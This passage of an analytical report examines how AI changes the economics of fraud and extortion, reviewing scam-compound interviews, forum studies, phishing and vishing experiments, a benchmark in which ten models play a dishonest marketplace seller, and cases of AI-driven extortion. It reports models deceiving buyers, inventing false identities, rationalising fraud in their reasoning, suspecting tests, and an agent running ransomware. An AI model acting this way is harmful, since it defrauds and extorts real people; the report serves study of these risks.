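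This would explain why companies adopted translation and polishing first. Those uses make each worker more productive, which may lead an employer to want more workers. In July 2026, IOM's director general, Amy Pope, expected trafficking into the compounds to keep growing unless governments took it more seriously, according to UN News. Her forecast doesn't fit well with companies replacing many of their workers, though recruitment could also keep growing if software took over some of the work while the business expanded.

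AI can also make captive labour cheaper. According to OHCHR, traffickers use AI models to search social media for people who seem short of money or worried about work, then approach them with false job offers. Translation helps them advertise in more countries. These tools may therefore bring more people into the compounds before they lead to anyone's release.

If translation tools make workers interchangeable, recruiters should care less about languages and education. The evidence conflicts. OHCHR found that recruits had become more varied, and one expert had met many survivors who didn't know how to use a phone. But 58% of the survivors in its survey, which covered only 19 people, had a graduate degree. Pope later said recruiters still looked for people with good English and often a degree.

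### What happens after somebody answers the phone

Telephone fraudsters automated dialling long ago. Software can ring thousands of numbers and play a recording, and a human worker takes over when somebody responds. In technical-support fraud, where the fraudster pretends to repair a healthy computer, the victim may make the call after seeing a false warning on the screen.

For *Dial One for Scam* (2017), Miramirkhani, Starov and Nikiforakis posed as victims and talked to 60 tech support scammers. On average, the scammer spent 17 minutes convincing them that the computer was infected, then asked for about $290. At that rate, one person can make three or four pitches an hour, and loses the time spent on any that fail. A pill spammer loses no comparable time, so this fraud passes the test for being labour-limited. The conversation is far shorter than in romance-baiting, but it happens by voice,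 so the scammer has no time to polish a reply.

Phone fraud can require a lot of work after the call. In 2020 a federal court in Texas sentenced Hitesh Patel to 20 years in prison for his role in a fraud run from call centres in India. Callers posed as American tax or immigration officials and threatened people with arrest unless they paid. A separate network of runners in the United States then collected and laundered the money, using prepaid cards and wire transfers. Software that could impersonate officials by phone could have replaced the callers, but the fraud would still have needed the runners.

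The 2017 study and Patel's fraud both predate language models that can hold a spoken conversation, so they show how much labour there was to replace but not how much software has replaced since. Hughes and colleagues quote one later example, a forum post from early 2025. The writer sold sexual content under a false face and answered messages with a cloned voice. He faked a photograph for customers who wanted more proof, and kept live deepfake video for "very specific cases". Even with this software, he rationed his own time much as a compound does.

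### What forum users do with AI

Collier, Clayton and colleagues argued in *Cybercrime is (often) boring* (2021) that much online crime is tedious maintenance and customer service. Hughes and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2021 paper, trace this work to early sellers whose tools were so hard to use that buyers kept asking for help. Sellers then found it more profitable to run the tools themselves and charge for the service. The people who kept these services running were often underpaid, overworked and bored.

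Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion of AI agents for running a criminal business, even though ordinary businesses already use chatbots to answer customers. Nobody on the forums was selling AI services for setting up servers, managing networks of infected computers or cashing out. Ordinary software could already do much of this, so AI had less to add than the tedium of the work might suggest.

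The researchers did find AI in schemes that earn very little per unit and had relied on automation for years. Forum users used it to generate blog posts that attract advertising money, run social media bots, and produce e-books on fashionable subjects. A successful e-book scheme might bring in a few hundred dollars a week. People still did a surprising amount of the work, pasting text back and forth, correcting it and making it sound more human, partly because platforms penalise content that looks automated.

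Scammers who used sexual or romantic chat turned to AI to handle more conversations, make a few conversations more convincing, and get fake profiles past identity checks. Success was uncommon. One forum user guessed that if 5,000 members copied a popular scheme involving an AI-generated influencer, 4,995 would fail, because the company behind the original had money for advertising and many fake followers.

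Here too, AI competed with cheap human labour. In late 2025, a forum user advised somebody who worked with a real woman to charge extra for her attention, and said customers who objected could pay an agency less for hired chatters in the Philippines. At least in that user's experience, people were still doing the cheaper work nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared.

The reliability of these findings depends on how the researchers chose which threads to read. They began with 808,526 threads that contained words such as "AI", "Claude", "prompt" or "model". They then removed those that began before November 2022, which left 97,895. Many of these had little to do with AI, since "model" can also mean a woman in a photograph. Two researchers then read 3,203 threads closely: 300 chosen at random, 300 spread across topics, and 2,603 that a language model had identified as being about AI-assisted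 programming.

So four-fifths of the close reading was of threads selected for talk about programming, which suits a study of hacking better than one of fraud. Hughes and colleagues recognised that the model's selection gave a misleading picture of the forums and relied on the other samples to correct it. One of the researchers went through more than 20,000 further discussions. But a fraudster who used ChatGPT every day and never mentioned it would not appear in any of the samples.

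The researchers argue that real progress would have left traces anyway, because forum users normally start selling guides and tools as soon as a method works. This is reasonable, but one of their own findings weakens it. Discussion of automated article-writing peaked early and then declined, and they suggest this happened because the methods had started to work and people no longer needed to talk about them. If so, a lack of discussion about other methods is weaker evidence that those methods have failed.

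### Compound workers and forum users compared

Taken at face value, one study found AI in universal daily use and the other found that it had changed little. The findings differ partly because Gressel and colleagues asked whether workers used AI, while Hughes and colleagues asked whether it had changed how criminal businesses operate. A company where every worker uses ChatGPT but the same staff do the same jobs in the same order would count as full adoption in the first study and as little disruption in the second.

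A compound manager can order hundreds of staff to use a tool, have an in-house team adapt it and train the staff for weeks. The tool helps them immediately because they write to victims in languages they don't speak. A typical forum user, by contrast, works alone or with a few others, has no training department and may be more interested in programming than in fraud.

The interviews are therefore the better guide to the volume of romance-baiting. The forums are more useful for judging whether AI lets ordinary people set up in crime on their own, and they show that, up to the end of 2025, it mostly did not. Neither study provides evidence about the groups in between, such as a call centre with 20 staff or a family business that runs rental scams.

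Both studies found that the groups mostly used ordinary commercial products, most prominently ChatGPT, and made little use of models built for criminals. In both, people still handled the important conversations, and cheap human labour remained competitive with software.

### Evidence from later and from AI companies

Both studies are getting old by the standards of AI. The compound interviews ended in 2025, the main forum sample on 10 December 2025, and the smaller follow-up in July 2026. In a seven-day trial with volunteers, Gressel and colleagues tested what a model could do without a worker, but a trial can't show what companies have adopted.

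AI companies can see what their users type, which interviewers cannot. In June 2025 OpenAI reported closing accounts, probably in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to write fraudulent job offers in six languages, promising high pay for trivial tasks. In August 2025 Anthropic described a chatbot with more than 10,000 monthly users that helped romance fraudsters write emotionally intelligent replies. Both cases involve the kind of work that compound insiders described, with a model writing messages and a person running the fraud.

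These reports have their own bias. A company sees only its own service and can describe only the accounts it catches, so its reports miss criminals who run a downloaded model on their own computers. Hughes and colleagues also point out that AI and security companies rarely publish the underlying data, and that the security industry has an incentive to present a small experiment as a major trend.

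Accounts from 2026 agree with the interviews. OHCHR, drawing on reports up to November 2025, described wide and growing use of AI to write scripts, find targets, impersonate people and launder money, but said the frauds often still needed direct human contact with the target. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Eric Huber said the tools assist the workers rather than replace them.

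The organisation of the fraud trade may be changing faster than its staffing. UNICRI reported in September 2026 that syndicates increasingly sell fraud tools and services to others. UNODC's regional representative, Delphine Schantz, compared their operating model to corporate franchising, according to OCCRP. A small group that bought a fake investment platform and a laundering service from a syndicate would have the parts of romance-baiting that a language model can't supply. It would still have to talk to victims, and without a compound's captive workers it would have much more reason to use software for that.

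## Experiments: can AI models do the conversational work, and at what cost?

Compound workers used ChatGPT to improve their messages but still sent them by hand. Researchers have used two methods to test whether software could do the whole job. Some had volunteers talk to an AI model and observed what they did, while others had a second model play the victim. Volunteers provide better evidence about how people behave than simulated victims do, but no ethics board will let researchers take their savings. Simulated victims can lose imaginary money hundreds of times at almost no cost.

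### A week of friendly messages

Gressel and colleagues recruited volunteers from a university community for what they described as a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a person and the other, unknown to the volunteers, was an AI agent that ran on two commercial models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Both partners followed a seven-day plan that the researchers had drawn from fraudsters' manuals and victims' chats, but the conversations stayed platonic.

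An ordinary chatbot would have been easy to recognise because it answers instantly, in tidy paragraphs, and never writes first. The researchers' software added pauses and typing mistakes, sent no messages at night and restarted conversations that had lapsed. It also summarised each day's chat so that the model could refer back to it. Building such software takes more engineering than using a ChatGPT account, which may be one reason the compounds hadn't done it.

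Of the 32 people who started, 22 finished. On standard questionnaires, they reported more trust in the AI partner than in the human one (p = 0.007, meaning chance alone would produce so large a difference about seven times in 1,000). They also sent the AI 70% to 80% of their messages. On the last day, both partners asked each volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten people (46%) did so for the AI and four (18%) for the human.

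The result on trust is more reliable than the one on apps. Everyone received both requests, so only the people who installed exactly one app provide evidence of a difference. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, a gap of this size would arise by chance about 3% of the time. If only three of them did, the figure is 7%, and it rises further as the overlap shrinks. The partners also recommended different apps. The human's was a puzzle app, and the AI's was a productivity app that it had said two days earlier it was helping a friend to improve. Some volunteers may have preferred a productivity app, or liked doing a small favour. Giving both partners the same app would have settled this.

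A fraudster who is about to recommend an investment needs to win emotional trust and to seem reliable. The AI did clearly better on emotional trust and feelings of connection, but its lead on reliability, meaning whether the partner would keep a promise, was small enough to be chance (p = 0.076).

The human partners were also weak competition. They came from the same university, had six hours of training and chatted as part of their normal work duties. Compound workers train for weeks and face violence if they miss their quotas, and Gressel and colleagues accept that a real syndicate would probably do better than their recruits. The trial compared software with unaided beginners, whereas a compound manager would compare it with experienced workers who already use ChatGPT.

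The trial better supports a simpler claim, that an AI agent can keep up a friendship for a week with people who think it is human. A few volunteers had doubts, but nearly all of those who did accepted its excuses. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers identified it correctly, compared with about 11 expected from guessing. They had evidently noticed something odd, but it hadn't put them off. Junior staff in a compound have to bring a victim to roughly this point before a senior colleague takes over.

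Real victims, however, can stop replying whenever they like. These volunteers had agreed to chat every day, so the trial couldn't measure how many strangers would have lost interest after the first message. The trial was also short compared with relationships that last for months. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending someone money.

### Phone calls and emails in 2024

Two experiments from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest because their models are several generations old. The first, *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024), tested voice phishing with a system called ViKing. The system transcribed the other person's speech, used a language model to write a reply and read the reply aloud in a synthetic voice.

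The researchers paid 240 people to play a secretary at an invented company. Each had a list of facts about the company, some of them confidential, and took three calls from the system. Two of the callers had harmless requests. The third tried to get the chief executive's direct number, the secretary's password or the secretary's social security number. Four groups of 60 received increasingly strong warnings beforehand:

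| Warning | Participants who gave the information |
|---|---|
| None: act professionally | 46 of 60 (77%) |
| Don't give confidential information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 (58%) |
| The same, with examples of what to protect | 23 of 60 (38%) |
| The company has already been a victim of such calls | 20 of 60 (33%) |

Overall, 52% of participants gave away something confidential. That is a poor estimate of what would happen in a real office, since the participants were expecting calls, were playing someone whose job is to help callers, and had nothing to lose. The decline from 77% to 33% across the four groups is more useful, because all of them were in the same artificial position. The experiment had no human callers, so it can't show whether a person would have done better.

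After learning that the callers were artificial, 82% of participants said they had realised it immediately or within a few exchanges. Some of this is probably hindsight, but if even half of them were right, people will give information to a caller they think is a machine, as long as the request sounds routine. The system had more trouble with pauses, often treating a gap as the end of the answer and interrupting people who were spelling out a password letter by letter.

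Figueiredo and colleagues put the cost of an average fraudulent call, which lasted just under two minutes, at $0.39. The synthetic voice accounted for 72% of that. Dividing by the success rates gives a cost per success of $0.50 with participants who received no warning and $1.16 with those who received the most thorough warning.

In the second experiment, which used email, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*) recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, by telling them they would receive targeted marketing emails. They divided the participants into groups. For two of the groups, an AI system searched the web for information about each person and wrote a personalised email, such as an invitation to collaborate on that person's research topic.

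| Email | Clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, slightly adapted | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI, corrected by a person | 56% |

The AI's research was accurate and useful for 88% of its targets, and for 4% it described the wrong person. Each group had only about 25 people, so the identical 54% rates are weak evidence that the AI matched the experts. The true rate for the AI emails could plausibly be anywhere between 35% and 71%. The advantage over ordinary spam is large enough to hold despite this uncertainty.

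Heiding and colleagues also did the AI's work by hand, taking about 23 minutes to research a person and another 10 to write the email. The AI system did both for about four cents. They calculated from figures like these that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. On their middle assumptions and an average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour, an expert writing by hand would lose $2 an hour, while someone using the AI system would make $95.

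That comparison is unfair to the expert because it counts 30 minutes of work for every recipient. In the experiment, the experts wrote one email, about interdisciplinary research, and sent it to everyone in their group. If the half-hour is spread over the 24 recipients, the $2 loss becomes a profit of about $77 an hour. Fraudsters who can find a few dozen people with the same interest could therefore already target them cheaply, and AI has the bigger advantage when potential victims have little in common and each needs a different message.

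The profit estimates are also rough because the researchers had no data on how many clicks lead to money. They used the rates at which visitors to legitimate websites become customers, from 0.6% to 7.9%, and left out the time it takes to steal from someone after the click. On the same assumptions, an offender would have to email between about 2,900 and 54,000 people to recover the estimated $16,120 cost of building the system, so one who wanted to send only a few hundred emails would do better to write them by hand.

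### Later tests with volunteers

A test on older people produced much lower figures. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Heiding and Lermen worked with Reuters journalists to recruit 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. They sent the volunteers 268 emails written by commercial AI models, up to three per person. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked a link, a rate of 4.5% per email sent.

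The abstract describes these 12 people as "successfully compromised", which is too strong. They clicked through to a page explaining the study, and a click is still several steps away from a loss. One of them, an 85-year-old retired physician, had recently almost lost money in a real fraud, but his bank declined the transaction.

The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, and getting several messages in a few days may have made them wary, so real click rates could be higher. Heiding and Lermen show that models can write emails that some older people click on. They did not test emails written by people, so they don't show that the models' emails work better than the ones fraudsters were already sending. The gap between 4.5% and the previous year's 54% has several possible causes, including age and the wording of the invitations. Another obvious one is that the 2024 system had researched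 every recipient.

Some researchers have stopped sending deceptive emails because of the ethical problems. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) instead had one group of people rate AI-written emails and another rate real phishing emails from an industry database, with harmless emails mixed in. These ratings can show which messages look suspicious to someone who is paying attention, but not what the same person would do with a full inbox and little time.

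### Ten models as dishonest sellers

*I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026), the newest test, replaced the victim with software. It used a fraud common on buy-and-sell sites, in which a seller offers a free item, asks for a delivery fee in advance, and never delivers. In the test, the item was a set of patio furniture and the fee was $70, or $35 now and $35 later if the buyer hesitated.

Earlier tests had mostly measured what models were able to do. In 2024, Fang, Bowman and Kang built voice agents that carried out common phone frauds from start to finish. In OpenAI's MakeMePay test, one model plays a con artist who tries to persuade another to hand over money. Squire tested whether ordinary commercial models would take part in a real type of fraud when asked. The instructions described the seller's task plainly, without the word "scam" or any trick to get round the models' safeguards.

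Each of ten models played both seller and buyer in 120 conversations, 30 with each of four types of buyer. The credulous buyer needed only to know where to send the money. The progressive buyer also wanted a delivery date and terms that didn't keep changing. The cautious buyer disliked paying in advance but would do it with some reassurance, such as paying only half. The guarded buyer wouldn't pay a stranger anything without evidence that they were a real person who could be found again.

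Of the 1,200 conversations, 737 (61%) ended with the buyer paying in advance, usually by the third turn. The models differed enormously:

| Model | Refused or warned the buyer | Buyer paid in advance | Agreed to payment on delivery | Buyer left | Cost per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 | 104 | 2 | 13 | 0.1¢ or less |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 102 | 10 | 8 | 0.4¢ |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 99 | 4 | 3 | 3.2¢ |
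| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 0 | 92 | 1 | 26 | 0.2¢ |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 0 | 90 | 29 | 1 | 4.1¢ |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0 | 89 | 12 | 17 | 0.3¢ |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 78 | 41 | 0 | 1.7¢ |
| Muse Spark | 55 | 58 | 1 | 6 | 1.6¢ |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 25 | 88 | 0 | 2.8¢ |
| Grok 4.7 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8¢ |

(Five inconclusive conversations are missing from the table.)

Grok refused every time, nearly always in its first message. Muse often dropped the role and told the buyer not to send money. Claude Opus usually stayed in the conversation but turned it into an honest sale, with payment when the furniture arrived. Counting only refusals and warnings would make Claude Opus look barely safer than models that took the money in most conversations.

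Claude Sonnet and GPT-6.1 took money from the three easier buyers in most or all conversations. The guarded buyer never paid either model in advance and nearly always got them to accept payment on delivery, but this concession mainly protects people who already know how to protect themselves.

In conversations where the seller played its part, the three easier buyers paid between 87% and 92% of the time, and the guarded buyer paid 21% of the time. Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM accounted for 46 of the guarded buyer's 50 payments. They often made up the details the buyer asked for. Kimi gave a false phone number in 16 of these conversations, and the buyer paid in all 16. A language model can produce a consistent false identity in seconds, so asking a stranger for a name and number protects the buyer less than it would against a human liar, who has to invent the details and remember them.

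Squire also examined the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. In 472 conversations, the reasoning or the messages identified the arrangement as a possible scam. The buyer kept the money in 339 of these and lost it in the other 133. In some of the 133, the model justified carrying on by writing statements such as "I do intend to deliver" in its reasoning, although there was no furniture or van. Recognising a fraud made a model less likely to complete it, but did not always prevent it.

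These figures depend on sorting the conversations correctly, and the study checked this carefully. One person classified 100 of the conversations without seeing the automatic labels and reached the same outcome for 92% of them. After Squire clarified the rules, a second person classified 30 of the same conversations and agreed with the first on every one.

### Why a simulated buyer says little about real ones

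The buyers' instructions largely determined the 61%, so it shouldn't be read as a success rate. All four buyers wanted the furniture and were willing to pay for delivery. The cautious buyer's instructions also listed what would persuade it, including the split payment that the seller's instructions told it to offer. The 92% payment rate among cautious buyers therefore mainly shows that two models could follow compatible instructions.

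Under Herley's model, almost everyone in the test was a viable target. On a real site, some people would insist on collecting the furniture, some would search for the seller's name, and many would send one message and forget about it. The test doesn't measure how common these people are, and an offender's profit depends heavily on that.

Another problem with using the same model on both sides is that training it to be more suspicious makes it harder to fool as a buyer, which also makes it look safer as a seller, even if it is just as willing to cheat. In 35 conversations, the Muse buyer treated a warning in its reasoning as a prompt injection, which is text planted to make an AI model disobey its instructions. A human buyer who read "do not send money" would be unlikely to object for that reason.

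The buyers also knew they were in a simulation, which may have made them more cooperative. The sellers were not told this, but in 90 of the 934 conversations with readable reasoning they suspected a test, partly because one payment address ended in "example.com". Most of these suspicions came from Claude Opus and Kimi. Squire thinks the suspicions may have made the models look slightly safer than they are.

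The test is much stronger evidence about the sellers. Eight of the ten models played the part in almost every conversation, so commercial safeguards do not reliably block this kind of work. An offender needs only one model that will play the part, so Claude Opus's good behaviour does not protect someone whose "seller" runs on DeepSeek. The cheapest models in the test were among those that complied most often.

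### Advice to fraudsters is a different test

In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute reached a conclusion that seems to conflict with Squire's. They put a series of requests to 14 models as if planning a romance fraud, an identity theft or the impersonation of a chief executive. The requests followed the crime from preparation to avoiding detection and expanding, much as a crime script does. An AI grader scored 20,088 answers on a scale of 1 to 6, using criteria the researchers had developed with law enforcement and policy experts.

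Most answers were of little use to an offender, with 88.5% scoring 1 or 2 on whether they supplied something usable, meaning a refusal or generic information. A smaller majority, 67.5%, scored 1 or 2 on whether they gave more than an ordinary web search would. Only 5.6% supplied ready-to-use material or better, though the share was 22.5% for models modified to remove their safeguards. Models helped more when a request included an innocent reason. The supposed criminal's technical skill made little difference.

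Mai and colleagues tested models as advisers, while Squire tested them doing the work. A model that adds little to what a fraudster knows about romance fraud may still be able to write to 50 people at once. For labour-limited offences, doing the work matters more than giving advice, because manuals already exist and the offender lacks time. The requests were also fixed in advance and the attempts to get round safeguards were simple, so a persistent offender would probably have obtained more. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, now a year old.

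A third kind of test measures whether models themselves behave fraudulently. According to Squire, *FraudBench* (2026), by Wei and colleagues, scores a model's response in a single exchange with a user. That can reveal a tendency to deceive, but not whether the deception would still work once the victim started asking questions.

### What a conversation costs

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers were cheaper than AI, but gave no figures. The experiments allow a rough check of that claim. For a low-paid employee, the table below uses the $5.47 Russian wage from Heiding and colleagues. For a captive, it uses $1 an hour, an invented figure that would correspond to spending $12 a day on food, space and guards for someone who works 12 hours.

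| Task | Human time | Employee at $5.47/hour | Captive at $1/hour | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call (2024) | 109 seconds | 17¢ | 3¢ | 39¢ |
| Researched email (2024) | 34 minutes | $3.10 | 57¢ | 4¢ |
| Marketplace chat (2026) | 5 minutes (assumed) | 46¢ | 8¢ | 1.5¢ |
| One week of romance-baiting | 105 minutes | $9.57 | $1.75 | 35¢ to $3.50 (estimated) |

The 2024 phone calls support the insiders. ViKing cost almost $13 per hour of conversation, more than twice the Russian wage. But employers also pay callers for time spent dialling and waiting, so ViKing would still have been cheaper than an employee on that wage who talked for less than about 43% of the shift. It would almost always have cost more than a captive at $1 an hour.

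For emails, AI was far cheaper than either kind of worker, unless one message could serve many recipients. It was also cheaper for marketplace chats. Squire's average of 1.5 cents per chat covers both sides of the conversation, although an offender would pay only for the seller's. Squire's figure of 2.5 cents per payment is the same total cost divided by the 737 buyers who paid. To match 1.5 cents per five-minute chat, a captive would have to cost 18 cents an hour, or about $2 for a 12-hour day, which would barely pay for food.

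Romance-baiting is harder to price because none of these studies published what it cost. The 105 minutes are the minimum that volunteers in the seven-day trial spent with each partner. For the AI, suppose the two sides exchange 40 messages a day and the software writes half, or 140 a week. Squire's conversations cost roughly a quarter of a cent per message, so at that rate the week would cost 35 cents. But a model reprocesses the earlier conversation each time it replies, and the software in the trial made extra calls to the model to manage timing and memory. If these made each message ten times as expensive, the week would cost $3.50.

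The captive's $1.75 falls in the middle of that range. It would drop to 35 cents if one worker handled five conversations in the same period, and compound workers often handle more. So the insiders may well have been right about long relationships in early 2025, even though short chats with a model already cost very little.

The claim is harder to believe for the cheapest models of late 2026. DeepSeek's conversations cost less than a fifteenth of Squire's average, which would lower the weekly cost to between 2 and 23 cents. However, Squire tested that model on chats that usually ended after three or four turns, and the model may not be able to keep up a convincing relationship for two months. A compound has little reason to test whether it can, because the saving would be a dollar or two a week.

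Cheap conversation should matter most for frauds that bring in small sums from each victim. If each victim pays $35, a marketplace fraudster who spends 46 cents per chat needs about one person in 77 to pay to break even. At 1.5 cents per chat, one in 2,300 is enough.

That calculation covers only the conversations. A marketplace fraudster also needs a listing and an account that the site hasn't removed. If the fraudster used a $70 identity, like those the romance-baiters bought, and the site blocked it after 200 conversations, the identity would add 35 cents to the cost of each conversation, more than 20 times the cost of the AI. The fraudster would then need about one person in 100 to pay, which isn't much better than doing the talking by hand with a free account.

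The tests also supplied someone for the model to talk to. Squire's buyers all wrote first and answered every message, and the volunteers in the seven-day trial had promised to chat. Outside the tests, people have to come across the offer and decide to reply, and a model can't make them do either by writing excellent replies.

The offender also has to keep the money. Simulated payments don't test this, because a real payment goes to an account that the victim can report and a payment company can freeze. Suppose an account costs $100 and receives ten payments of $35 before it is frozen. The account adds $10 to the cost of each payment, which is 400 times the 2.5 cents it cost to persuade the buyer with Squire's models.

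## Extortion and blackmail

People who pay an extortionist usually know they are dealing with a criminal and pay to prevent something worse, whereas most people who pay a fraudster have believed a lie. The extortionist therefore doesn't need to spend weeks befriending the victim, but does need something to threaten them with, and looking for it can take a lot of reading.

### Where the hours go

An extortionist who has obtained material still has to find the damaging part, judge what the victim can pay, make the threat, negotiate and collect. How much work this takes depends on the victim.

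| Step | Organisation | Person with private messages | Sextortion victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the material | Break into a network, copy files | Break into a phone or email account | Persuade the victim to send a sexual image |
| Find what is damaging | Search up to terabytes of files | Read years of messages | Almost no work |
| Judge what the victim can pay | Study accounts and contracts | Look for signs of income and savings | Mostly guesswork |
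| Threaten and negotiate | Days or weeks, often against professionals | Private conversation | Private conversation, often rushed |
| Collect | Cryptocurrency | Whatever the victim can manage | Gift cards, payment apps |

Gangs that attack organisations used to encrypt a victim's files with ransomware and sell the victim the key, which spared them most of the work of reading the files. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) attributes this choice to the cost of labour. Almost any victim probably has some secret worth more than the files, but finding a different secret for each of a thousand victims took too much work, so gangs used the one threat that worked on nearly everybody.

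Better backups have weakened the threat of leaving a victim's files encrypted. Unit 42's *Extortion Activity No Longer Requires Encryption for Payment* reports that incident responders at the security company Palo Alto Networks found encryption in 78% of the extortion cases they handled in 2025, down from around 90% or more in the previous four years. A gang that only copies files and threatens to publish them has to know what is in them if it wants to frighten anyone in particular. The move away from encryption has therefore made reading stolen files more valuable to gangs, just as AI has made it much cheaper.

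### Reading what was stolen

The best-documented case of AI doing this work is in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025). In about a month, one offender used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to steal data from what the company believed were at least 17 organisations, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

Claude Code scanned for vulnerable systems, helped the offender move through the networks and sorted thousands of stolen records. It then used the victims' financial files to work out how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes that quoted their own figures and the regulations for their industry. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000, and a few were higher. Deadlines were 48 to 72 hours. It also drew up "profit plans" that compared blackmailing the organisation with selling the data or extorting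 the individuals named in it. In an example that Anthropic reconstructed, those individuals were a charity's biggest donors.

Anthropic concluded that one person with AI could now do the work of a criminal team. That seems fair for the intrusions and the paperwork. The company banned the accounts but did not report whether any victim had paid, so the case is no evidence that tailored extortion notes earn more than crude ones.

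FulcrumSec, a group that started around September 2025, is closer to a working business. Uren (2026), in *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations*, describes how it breaks in by simple means, such as exposed passwords, and uses AI only afterwards. In June 2026 the group claimed to have taken 700,717 files from the drug company Novo Nordisk. At one minute per file, a person would need nearly six years of full-time work to go through them. FulcrumSec said a team of AI agents had analysed the company's private models, and that the stolen data could save a competitor three to five years of development. Its opening demand was $25 million.

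In another case FulcrumSec traced the same users through several of a victim's databases. Cybersecurity Dive quotes analysts at the security company GuidePoint, who thought this would have required inside knowledge, "a substantial period of focused human attention" or AI. This is a clear example of a step that human labour can limit. The group also gives journalists and researchers formatted reports on its thefts, which adds to the pressure on victims. After stealing files from the technology company Avnet, it claimed to have had ChatGPT summarise them and to have paid for this with an access key also stolen from Avnet.

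Extortionists also use AI in negotiations. DragonForce, an older ransomware group, tells victims that it has lawyers on staff who understand the victims' legal exposure, and GuidePoint believes a language model helps make this pressure plausible. According to Uren, both groups sometimes get paid. Nobody has established how much AI added to what any competent thief could have charged for the same files.

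### Break-ins that earned nothing

Other offenders have used AI to break into networks but struggled to make money from the access. Uren contrasts FulcrumSec with two such hackers, one who breached nine Mexican government agencies within weeks and another who breached at least 14 companies. The second, apparently a young man in Addis Ababa, was inexperienced and asked Claude to edit a CV with his full name on it. Researchers who read his logs found nothing to confirm that he had made any money, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*.

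JadePuffer is a stranger case because software also ran most of the extortion. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes an AI agent that the security company Sysdig watched breaking into a server and moving on to a production database. When a login failed, the agent identified a likely cause and issued a fix within 31 seconds. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a note demanding Bitcoin. Clark calls this the first documented ransomware operation that a language model drove from end to end, though CyberScoop points out that the agent did not carry out every step. Nobody knows, for example, where it got the database password.

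The agent had generated a random encryption key and displayed it once, but did not save it or send it anywhere, so a victim who paid would have got nothing back. The Bitcoin address was the one that Bitcoin's documentation uses as an example, and a model could easily have reproduced it from training data. Uren took this as a further sign that the payment scheme was poorly thought out. But the address also belongs to a live wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin, and Clark could not tell whether JadePuffer's operator controlled it.

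That failure is a poor basis for conclusions, because keeping hold of a key is a small engineering problem and the operator seems to have solved it almost at once. Less than three weeks later, *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) reported that the same contact address had appeared in a new, purpose-built ransomware program. This one locked its key so that the operator could recover it, and the note offered decryption by email. Sysdig still saw no stolen files and no website on which to publish them, so a victim with recent backups had little reason to reply.

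### More attacks for about the same money

Ransom payments stayed roughly flat in 2025 while the number of attacks that gangs claimed rose by 50%, which suggests that breaking in and reading stolen data are not the only limits on extortion. The cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis counted about $820 million in payments in 2025, against $892 million in 2024, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. It expects the 2025 total to end up near $900 million as it finds more payments. Income per claimed attack therefore fell by roughly a third to two-fifths.

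TRM Labs, which also traces cryptocurrency, similarly found that payments held steady at around $850 million while the number of victims named on the websites where gangs publish stolen data rose by over 40%. It also identified 93 new ransomware variants, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Ransomware Activity Continues to Expand But Payments to Bad Actors Stagnated* (2026). Chainalysis reported that police action had broken large gangs into many small ones. The number of victims has kept growing since, with 2,279 reported in the second quarter of 2026, 43% more than a year earlier, according to GuidePoint Security's *Ransomware Insights from Q2 2026* (2026).

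These lists of victims exaggerate the growth a little. Gangs mostly use them to shame organisations that haven't paid, so the lists get longer when more victims refuse, even if attacks don't increase. Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) gives quarterly figures for the share of victims who pay, from Coveware, a firm that handles extortion cases for victims. The figures average about 30% for 2024 and 24% for 2025. If gangs listed everyone who refused, that change would lengthen the lists by 9%, far less than 40% or 50%. The rest of the growth must come from more attacks or more false claims of attacks.

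In the second quarter of 2026, 19% of Coveware's cases ended in payment, the lowest share it has recorded. For cases that involved data theft without encryption, the share was 15%. But the consultancy S-RM found that 24% of victims paid in 2025, up from 14% the year before, according to DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026). In Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), 48% of victims with encrypted data had paid, close to the four-year average. Sophos leaves out victims who never lost access to their files, which would raise its figure but doesn't explain S-RM's increase. The fall in payment rates is probably real for data theft and less certain for encryption.

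The falling price of access to hacked networks is another hint about the bottleneck. Some hackers specialise in breaking into networks and selling the access to extortionists. The Record, citing the firm Darkweb IQ, reports that the average price fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, with an oversupply of cheap, hard-to-use access. One would expect such an oversupply if extortionists had more ways in than they could turn into money.

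Uren sees gangs responding in opposite ways. The people behind the INC and Lynx ransomware appear to be using AI to break into more organisations, to make up for being paid less often. FulcrumSec uses AI to extort more from each organisation.

### What a victim gets for the money

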